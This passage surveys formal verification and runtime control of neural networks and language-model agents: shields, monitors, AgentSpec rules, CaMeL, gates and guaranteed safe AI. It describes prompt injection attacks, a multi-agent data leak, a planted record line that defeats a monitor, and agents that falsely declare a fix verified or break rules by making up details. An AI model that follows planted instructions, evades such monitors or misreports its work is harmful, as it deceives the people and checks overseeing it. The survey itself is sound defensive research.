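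Of the 3,373 questions on the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The questions varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to some or all of the pixels? | 18 of 18 |
| Controller for a small flying robot | 275 | Does the robot settle into stable flight from a given region? | 80 of 80 |
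| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Does the certificate hold in every state within set limits? | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Does the label survive rewording? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label survive a tiny change to every pixel? | 123 of 200 |

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but difficulty depends less on size than on how many units could be either on or off within the permitted inputs. Slightly changing one pixel of one photograph leaves most units in one state, so few need to be split into separate cases. Proving a property of every possible photograph would be far harder, and nobody knows how to write "contains a cat" as a formula over pixels.

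The proof about the flying robot is closer to what an agent needs, because the property concerns the robot's movement over time. However, the guarantee applies to a model of the robot's flight, which is itself a small network that researchers trained to imitate the real dynamics.

The sentence classifiers are meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks it for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the steps after that. The verifier found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties. Some of these counterexamples may not matter, because each property covers every point in a box around the reworded sentences, including points that no real sentence produces.

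These verifiers' answers are also less certain than a proof that Lean has checked. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. Many of their algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on rounded numbers. Hatfield-Dodds wanted his $1,000 proof to close this gap. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to support every "proved" answer with a proof that a separate program can check.

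### Transformers

The language models behind most current AI agents are transformers, which are much harder to verify. On the vision transformers in the competition, one tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties. This result needs confirmation, because no other tool reported more than 123 and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given transformer produce a given answer. This problem is undecidable for a sufficiently expressive class of transformers. With numbers of a fixed width, as in real computers, it becomes decidable but may take exponential time or worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that verification is EXPSPACE-hard even for a simple design in which each attention step uses only one position in the text. This means that verification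 can require exponential memory, because a small transformer can keep track of an enormous counter. One way to model-check a transformer is to convert it into an automaton, but a transformer of size *n* can need an automaton with roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ states.

Unlike the result about ReLU networks, this one doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. It is still a worst-case result that covers texts of any length, so a particular transformer with limited input might be easier to verify.

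Testing every input is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts that are 20 fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes the model's answers may have to try them all, so practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure a proof can use.

Researchers have made some progress on proofs about parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on what single early attention layers in GPT-2 compute when the input changes slightly. Each check took about a second on this 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters. But bounds on one early layer are far from enough to predict what the model will write.

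### The cost in accuracy

Sometimes a proof fails because the property is false. A change too small to notice can make an ordinary image classifier mistake a dog for a truck, so no one can prove that the classifier resists such changes. In *certified training*, engineers train a network to resist them in a way that a verifier can confirm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the usual measure of success, *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer stays correct under every permitted change.

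CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks have exceeded 95% accuracy on it since about 2016. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best networks with certified training, where each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 255:

| Permitted change to each colour value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
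| 2 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

So a guarantee against tiny changes lowers ordinary accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and one against slightly larger changes lowers it by nearly forty. This is the clearest measured case of a guarantee reducing ability. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the certified networks, because they resist attacks that ordinary networks don't. An attacker who may change each colour value by 8 can fool an ordinary network on almost every image.

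A second drawback of the wide network is that it is harder to verify. It is more accurate than the normal network on unaltered images but has a lower certified accuracy for changes of 2. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wide network, compared with 6.6% for the normal one, and this difference is more than enough to explain the lower certified accuracy. The wide network may therefore be just as robust as the normal one.

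Certified accuracy also depends on which input changes the guarantee covers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) cites 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of limited total size. Within that limit, one colour value can change by 36, or all 3,072 can change by less than 1 each.

A statistical guarantee places fewer restrictions on the network. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) gives an upper bound of 12.4% on the error rate of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. But the bound applies to the average over new photographs of the same kind, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image is classified correctly or rule out errors caused by deliberate tampering.

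### Copying a network into a decision tree

Engineers can replace a network with something simpler that behaves almost identically, instead of verifying the network itself. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues that copies a network's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, into a decision tree. For the corridor robot, such a tree might check whether anyone is in the corridor, then whether the robot is within two metres of it, continuing until it reaches an action.

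VIPER starts with a trained network and repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policy act and record the situations it gets into. The network acts in the first round, and the latest tree does so afterwards.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose. Give more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Train a new tree on everything recorded so far.

At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best. Recording the situations the tree itself reaches matters because a small mistake may lead the tree to one the network never reached.

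A decision tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21 on a version of the video game Pong. Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree for a simpler Pong never loses, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each tree did as well as the network it copied, so the guarantee did not reduce performance.

These games had only a few inputs, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle. A tree that had to work from raw camera images would probably be enormous. Even trees that a verifier can handle may be too complex for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees can sometimes perform as well. The guarantee covers only the tree, so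 the tree has to control the robot instead of the network.

### Short proofs need explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied how understanding a network affects what we can prove about it. They trained very small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

Suppose a transformer receives four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The longest proof is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, which gives its exact accuracy. With ten numbers, this would take more than 10¹⁸ runs. Now suppose we discover that the transformer pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. We can then check that it pays more attention to the larger of any two numbers by a wide enough margin, which involves only 64² = 4,096 pairs, and that it copies each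 number correctly. This proof is far shorter, but it is valid only if it also accounts for everything else the weights do.

The main obstacle is that the weights contain many small deviations from the neat mechanism, with no pattern anyone can describe. A short proof has to assume the worst about each one. If there are 100 deviations of up to 0.01 each, they will usually partly cancel to a total of around 0.1, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. Such errors compound through the calculation and loosen the bound. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which is close to what ARC is trying to produce.

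A loose bound is informative because it shows that an explanation has left something out, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations. In a 2024 follow-up to earlier work on compact proofs, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. Their explanation let them prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, whereas explanations from earlier papers led to no useful bound.

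The largest language models are many millions of times larger than these networks. If researchers learn to explain large networks the way programmers can explain ordinary code, shorter proofs should follow. But much of what large networks do may have no short explanation, in which case verifiers will need another approach.

### A shield for the corridor robot

Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and guard it with a small program that they can prove correct. In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error, such a program is called a *shield*. It computes in advance which actions are safe in each state and lets the network choose only among those.

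To see why this takes some calculation, suppose the corridor robot can be stopped, slow (one metre per step) or fast (two metres per step). At each step, it can change its speed by one level, and it then moves at the new speed. After each of its moves, a person may walk into the corridor, unless the robot is already inside and the light is on. The specification is the usual one, that the robot and a person are never in the corridor together. We compute the shield as follows:

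1. Forbid every move that takes the robot into an occupied corridor.
2. Look for states where this leaves no permitted move. There is one: the robot is a metre from the corridor and going fast, with a person inside. Braking brings it down to slow, which still carries it in. Mark this state as unsafe.
3. Forbid every move that might lead to an unsafe state. Since a person may walk in at any time, the robot must never finish a move one metre from the corridor at fast speed, even if the corridor is empty.
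4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Here there is nothing more to forbid, because from every other state the robot can brake in time.

A monitor that only blocked the robot from entering an occupied corridor would sometimes act too late. The shield acts early enough and still blocks very few actions. If the robot is three metres from an empty corridor and moving fast, the shield makes it slow down for one step, which leaves it a metre behind where it would have been.

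*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines safe states in the same way, as those from which the agent can stay safe whatever its surroundings do. The calculation covers every permitted choice, so the guarantee holds for any network before, during and after training.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. Before the learner, it provides a list of safe actions to choose from. After the learner, it replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. They tried shields on simulated tasks including a robot on a grid, a car and a water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its valve has to stay in any new position for a few seconds, so the shield has to close it well before the tank is full. The shielded learners kept to their specifications even while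 training, and in several tasks they learned faster than unshielded ones.

### Monitors for moving machines

A real robot's speed and position vary continuously, so nobody can list its states. In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer handled this with theorem proving. Engineers write down how the machine moves and prove that it stays safe whenever its actions meet a certain condition. For our robot, the condition might be that the braking distance, v²/2b, is less than the distance to the corridor, where *v* is its speed and *b* is how quickly it can slow down. If the robot is moving at two metres per second and can slow by one metre per second every second, it needs two metres to stop. A monitor derived from the proof then checks each action that the learner proposes.

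Fulton and Platzer also included a monitor that compares what happens with what the model's equations predict, so it can detect that the robot is braking too slowly on a wet floor. The guarantee then no longer applies, and their method lets the learner try actions that the proof would not have allowed, on the grounds that the old rules may no longer be safe. This is reasonable if the alternative is to follow a plan based on false assumptions, but it means that the robot has the least protection when conditions differ most from the model.

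In 2019 they improved on this by giving the agent several models and allowing only actions that are safe in every model it hasn't yet ruled out. If the brakes might be only half as good, the robot must leave four metres instead of two until it has evidence that they work properly. This also helps with the worn brakes that would invalidate a fixed model, provided one of the models allows for wear.

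### What shields cost

A shield lowers an agent's reward if the behaviour with the highest reward is unsafe, or if the shield restricts the agent more than safety requires. Recent experiments suggest that the benefits can outweigh this loss. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in two small grid worlds, one with slippery ground near lava and the other with an opponent to avoid. Shielded agents reached high rewards early in training, while unshielded ones continued to break the safety rules or failed to learn the task. The shield already kept the shielded agents safe, so they could concentrate on reaching the goal.

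Any step near the lava carries some risk on slippery ground, so the shields in these worlds limit the probability of disaster rather than rule it out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that such shields usually need a memory to be both safe and permissive. Suppose a robot may take a total risk of 1% on a trip of ten moves. A shield without memory might have to limit every move to 0.1%. A shield that tracks earlier moves could allow a single move with a risk of 0.5% if the others were harmless, but it needs more computation at each step.

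Shields have greater drawbacks when there is no model of the environment to start from. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that learn the risks from the agent's experience. The agent has to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is safe, so a strict shield may keep blocking harmless actions, while a lenient one may allow dangerous actions before it has learned the risk.

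Even a perfect shield depends on its sensors. If the corridor shield uses a camera to detect people, the images probably go through a neural network, so the proof about the shield depends on an image classifier, which is hard to certify. Engineers can reduce this dependence with a simpler sensor, such as a light beam across the entrance, but only where such a sensor can detect the danger.

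## Language-model agents inside checked boundaries

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model and acts on the replies. The program offers the model *tools*, such as searching a mailbox, sending an email or transferring money. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, which names the tool and gives its arguments, for example transfer(100, Bob). The program runs the call and includes the result in the next text it sends.

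Nobody can prove much about the language model. But the model only writes text, and every transfer or file deletion has to be carried out by ordinary code. Deep Blue had a similar structure, so one could prove that its moves were legal without understanding how it chose them. If the same approach works here, a guarantee about tool calls need not cover the whole agent. It would still have to do so to rule out harm in the text itself, such as a misleading answer to the user.

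### A rule before each call

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small language for rules that a program checks while an agent runs. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The agent might one day pick a different Bob, so the user adds a rule:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
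end
```

Whenever the language model proposes an action, the program does the following:

1. It pauses and looks for rules whose trigger matches the action, here an attempted transfer.
2. It evaluates the conditions of each matching rule, which are short Python functions. The exclamation mark means "not".
3. If all the conditions hold, it enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a substitute action or asking the language model to reconsider.
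4. If no rule applies, it runs the action.

The checks took a few milliseconds, while the agents in the tests took 10 to 25 seconds per task. With this rule in place, no money goes to anyone outside the family without the user's approval, whatever the language model writes. That assumes the list of family members is right and the agent has no other way to move money. Asking the language model to reconsider offers less assurance, because the outcome then depends on the model.

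Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot. Without them, it carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the dangerous instructions by letting the robot pour liquids only onto listed items, such as houseplants. When OpenAI's language model o1 wrote the rules instead, one of them banned pouring altogether. Both rules stop the robot from pouring water on a laptop, but o1's also stops it from watering the plants.

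Good rules are harder to write for a very general tool. A coding agent may have just one tool, which runs any Python program the agent writes. By Rice's theorem, no rule can always tell what such a program will do, so the AgentSpec rules check its text for warning signs, such as a web address outside an approved list. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 they missed, 58 did not contain the intended flaw, which leaves 31 real failures. The rules are useful as a filter, but they don't guarantee catching every harmful program.

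### Keeping instructions apart from data

In a *prompt injection* attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, and a language model that reads it follows them as if they came from the user. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, defends against this by dividing the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

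1. A *privileged* language model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, which the privileged language model never sees.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* language model. This one has no tools and can only return a value.
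4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at three, and Bob's address is somewhere in a shared channel. The plan might be:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined("Find Bob's address", messages)
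send(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

If someone has planted instructions in the channel telling the agent to forward the user's files, the privileged language model never reads those instructions. The quarantined model does, and they may affect its output, but the most it can do is return the wrong address. A policy can then block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting property: the agent makes only the tool calls that its plan permits, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of an "if" statement the agent takes, but it can't add a branch. This holds however easily untrusted data can mislead the quarantined language model, so it requires no proof about the model's weights. The property doesn't ensure that the plan is sensible, or that a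 summary of an untrusted document is accurate.

CaMeL's developers acknowledged that they had not treated it formally. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. For instance, a value's type may be unknown until the program runs.

CaMeL also makes the agent less flexible, because the privileged language model has to plan without seeing the data. The agent therefore can't carry out a request like "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the plan depends on what the email says. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. An agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks without CaMeL and 30.0% with it, and the success rate of attacks fell from 30.7% to zero. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL, with 29 of the 97 tasks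 completed and no successes in 629 attacks.

Losing half the tasks is a large loss, but GPT-4o-mini is a small language model from 2024, and writing a correct program without seeing the data is hard for it. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss in completed tasks tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. Better planning should therefore recover many of the lost tasks, but not those that require the agent to take new instructions from what it reads, because CaMeL is designed to prevent that.

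The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinator instructed both. When the coordinator asked the notifier to send somebody a summary of the applicants, it put the summary inside the request. Each agent kept to a plan based on information it treated as trusted, but the notifier trusted the whole request, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

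The remedy is to send data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged language model never reads. In tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. Although 0.2% is low, an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

### Model-checking a plan before it runs

A CaMeL plan is a short program with few branches, which makes it easy to model-check. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a system model in which each state is a point in the program. It treats a loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, so the model stays finite however many times the loop runs. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps every order of steps that the real plan allows.

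The plan for messaging Bob has five states: the start, the three steps and the end. One specification requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source whenever the agent sends a message. The model checker finds that the plan violates this and returns the path to the violation. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged language model, which revises the plan. This happens before any tool runs, so no actions need to be undone.

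Checking the whole plan can also guarantee liveness properties, which a runtime monitor can't enforce. For example, a model checker can confirm that an agent will eventually close any ticket it opens for a security incident.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent in a security team, such as "resolve or escalate every ticket" and "confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it", and a plan to break each one. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL's own checks rejected one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what model checking can add but not how often agents need it. CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, because the others depend on facts unknown until the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

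### A workflow modelled in Lean

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, apply theorem proving to looser plans. Their *workflows* are graphs of steps, and each step is an instruction in English, such as "find the cause of the bug" or "check the fix". The system checks a workflow in three layers:

1. **Structure.** Lean checks that the agent can reach every step, and that each step reads only variables that are available by then.
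2. **Meaning.** A language model annotates each step with preconditions and postconditions. Lean then checks that the earlier steps establish the preconditions of every later one.
3. **Runs.** After the agent has run, the system checks whether the steps really achieved their postconditions. It uses Lean or Python where it can, and another language model for conditions that nobody has formalised.

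The proof about meaning assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the language model can achieve its postconditions. Lean therefore proves that the steps fit together, but not that the agent will carry them out. In one run on a real software problem, the agent declared a fix verified while tests were still failing. SEVerA checks each output against its contract before using it and has a fallback if the check fails.

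These proofs can still expose badly designed workflows. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly picked three that passed verification and three that failed, and tried them with five language models, including GPT-5.2:

| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved |
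| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct |

In a typical fault, a step relied on information that an earlier step had found but the workflow hadn't passed on. Each group had only three workflows, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36 of 1,460 annotations, and correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed.

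### Asking the language model in every state

It is also possible to include the language model in the guarantee without looking inside it. Dennis Gross, Helge Spieker and Arnaud Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start from a system model of the surroundings, including the probability of each outcome, and then build a model of the agent's behaviour:

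1. Describe the starting state to the language model in words and ask what to do.
2. Convert the reply into an action.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, along with its probability.
4. Do the same for each new state until there are no more.
5. Use Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance, to calculate the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

For the corridor robot, this would take at most five questions. In Frozen Lake, one of the tasks Gross and colleagues used, an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares, four of which are holes. The ice is slippery, and the agent goes sideways two times out of three. In another task, a taxi must avoid running out of fuel. The small open language models they tested, from Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, generally did worse than networks trained specifically for these tasks.

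By keeping a language model's surroundings very simple, this method gives exact results about the model's choices without anyone having to understand its weights, and it works for a model of any size. But the results apply only to the exact wording of the prompts and to fixed random seeds, which make the model always give the same reply to the same prompt. The agent also can't have a memory, because if each prompt included the conversation so far, every possible conversation would be a separate state and the number of states would explode.

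*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the same procedure to check policies that language models write. It compares each policy's probability of success with the highest probability any policy could achieve, which shows whether a poor result comes from the policy or the task.

### Proofs about permissions

Engineers can also prove what an agent's permissions allow, regardless of what the agent decides. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks every request the agent sends out. The supervisor can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real passwords and adds them to a request only after approving it, so the agent never has them.

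The policy that the supervisor enforces may contain permissions that look harmless separately but are dangerous together, so OpenShell includes a prover for policies. According to the proposal to add it (zredlined, 2026), the prover checks whether any given policy lets data leave the sandbox, and whether it lets the agent write something when the policy's author meant it only to read. The prover uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If Z3 shows that no permitted sequence of requests lets data out, the result holds for any language model in the sandbox, provided that the supervisor works and the prover's description of the permissions is accurate.

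A proof like this covers no part of the agent, so it contradicts the premise that a guarantee must cover all of it. The drawback is that permissions are coarse. If an agent's job includes sending email, its policy has to let some data out, and the prover can't distinguish a helpful email from a harmful one.

### The verifier tax

A safe agent may not be much use if it gets stuck when an unsafe action is blocked. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 simulated conversations in which customers asked an airline or a shop to change something. In two of their three set-ups, a verifier checked each action before the agent took it. The verifier blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of conversations ended with the right result and no broken rules. Agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the fragments of text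 that a language model reads and writes. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax.

The introduction to *The Verifier Tax* describes the 94% as a share of conversations, but the results section defines it as a share of forbidden proposals. That definition makes the verifier look more effective, because an agent that makes the same forbidden proposal three times adds three successful blocks to the total.

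The results without a verifier show that blocking did not cause the low rate of safe success:

| Language model | Task | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with the rules | All success, no verifier | All success, verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
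| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The verifier made little difference to either measure. The main problem was that the agents kept breaking the rules, mostly by making up details they should have looked up or asked for. An audit found this in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations at the shop, where the verifier supposedly blocked 94% of forbidden proposals. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the audit counted different things.

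The experiment didn't test a formal guarantee. The verifier was the agent's own language model with a different prompt, so it could make the same mistakes. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations, so it barely affected the averages, but a guarantee can't allow exceptions. Both language models, GLM-4-9B (2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025), are also small and old by late 2026 standards, and a stronger agent would probably recover more easily from a rejection.

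### Gates written as code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, came closer to testing a formal guarantee. They used a similar airline benchmark with permissive tools. If the agent cancels a ticket against the airline's policy, the cancellation goes through without an error message. In 78% of failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

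They added four *gates*, short pieces of ordinary code. Before the agent changes the database, a gate compares the proposed call with the current records and either allows it or rejects it with a reason. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with the share of tasks that the agent completed five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%.

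Blocking forbidden changes helped because such changes usually ruined the task. For instance, a customer might lie to get a ticket cancelled, when the right outcome is to leave the ticket alone. The language model tended to accept the customer's claim, but the gate checked the records. In one such task, agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without it.

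Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, only 2 of them correctly. In an audit of five candidate gates, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A gate always gives the same answer in the same situation, but its author may have encoded the wrong rule. Reddy and colleagues designed the gates to let a call through if the gate crashes, whereas a formal guarantee would require a crashed gate to block the call.

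Gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules. In a simulated shop with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate reject corrected requests. With the airline gates, the success rate of GPT-5.2, a much stronger language model from December 2025, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test and regard it only as suggestive. A newer language model may attempt fewer forbidden changes, so the gates would have fewer to block, but they would still block any it did attempt.

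### What a check can see

In November 2026, however, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reported that none of the gates it tested significantly reduced forbidden changes on the same airline and shop benchmark. The study ran 2,160 conversations. Without gates, the agent made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. The gates checked the evidence before a change, sent a rejected change back to the agent to correct, or stopped and handed the conversation to a person.

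Im's records suggest that this happened because the gates read a digest of the evidence, which left out facts such as the status of an order and whether the customer had proved who they were, and so rejected valid requests. Reddy's gates read the database directly. Im also found that a language model was a poor judge of finished conversations. It approved at least 10 of the 11 that people had confirmed contained a forbidden change, and a stronger model approved 6. Simply comparing whether a change was due with whether one had occurred caught all 11, but this relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a real company wouldn't have.

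Missing information also limits more sophisticated monitors. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five rules in a temporal logic that can refer to particular people, files and times. Each rule says that a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or moving money, needs an earlier approval. They applied the rules to recordings of agents from existing benchmarks:

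| Recordings | Share that the rules flagged |
|---|---|
| 483 chains of calls ending in a harmful action | 71.8% |
| 1,931 successful attacks on AgentDojo agents | 70.1% |
| 123 harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |

Blocking three harmless runs in ten would be unacceptable for most uses. But the recordings rarely include approvals, so in practice the rules flagged nearly every risky type of action. In the banking tasks, where transfers are routine, they flagged 79% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the analysis of the 483 chains with other monitors, including one whose core is formally proven correct. All of them flagged the same chains, so a verified monitor doesn't make up for approvals missing from the recordings.

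More detailed records allow better rules, such as one that permits a payment only if the agent has already seen the recipient in a trustworthy place. But an attacker may be able to write to the records. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the recipient to come from the specific lookup that should supply it closed this gap without causing more false alarms. CaMeL's tags serve a similar purpose by recording where each value came from.

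In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce what language-model agents do. They found no approach that combined soundness, completeness, the ability to handle large problems, formal statements that mean what people intended, and agents that remain useful. They gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings. The verifier tax, which they consider the most consequential finding, comes from a single study. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before Reddy and colleagues published their results.

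An approach can be worth using without meeting all five aims. Completeness is the easiest to give up, since a gate that sometimes blocks a harmless action can still guarantee that no forbidden one gets through. This reduces usefulness more the more often the gate blocks harmless actions, and all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct.

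## Whether the world and the harm can be written down formally

In the airline experiment, the cancellation gate never blocked a legitimate request. The check was easy because the airline had a short cancellation policy and a database with the facts about every ticket. An agent that deals with people more generally has no such policy or database to rely on. To guarantee that it never harms anyone, somebody would need to write a system model that covers its effects on people and a specification that defines harm. The dispute is over whether anyone can write these accurately enough to make the proof worth having.

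### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of designs with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. It has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where its authors are unsure, it should allow for too many possibilities and not too few.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would deliberate about how much risk to accept.
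- A *verifier* produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

The AI itself can remain a mystery, because the verifier can check its outputs one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
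| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. The corridor guarantee has roughly a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. Levels can also vary within one system, which might have a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby.

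Because the guarantee can be a probability, it can allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the agent stays safe in the model for *n* steps. Then it stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. The agent may do far better than the bound, but nobody has proved that it will. One proposal is to approve a system for a limited time and shut it down unless it passes verification again, but this helps only if somebody has checked the model against events in the meantime.

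### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made a stronger claim, that proof is "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). They reason that even a superintelligent machine can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, so people can check its proofs with little computation and without trusting it.

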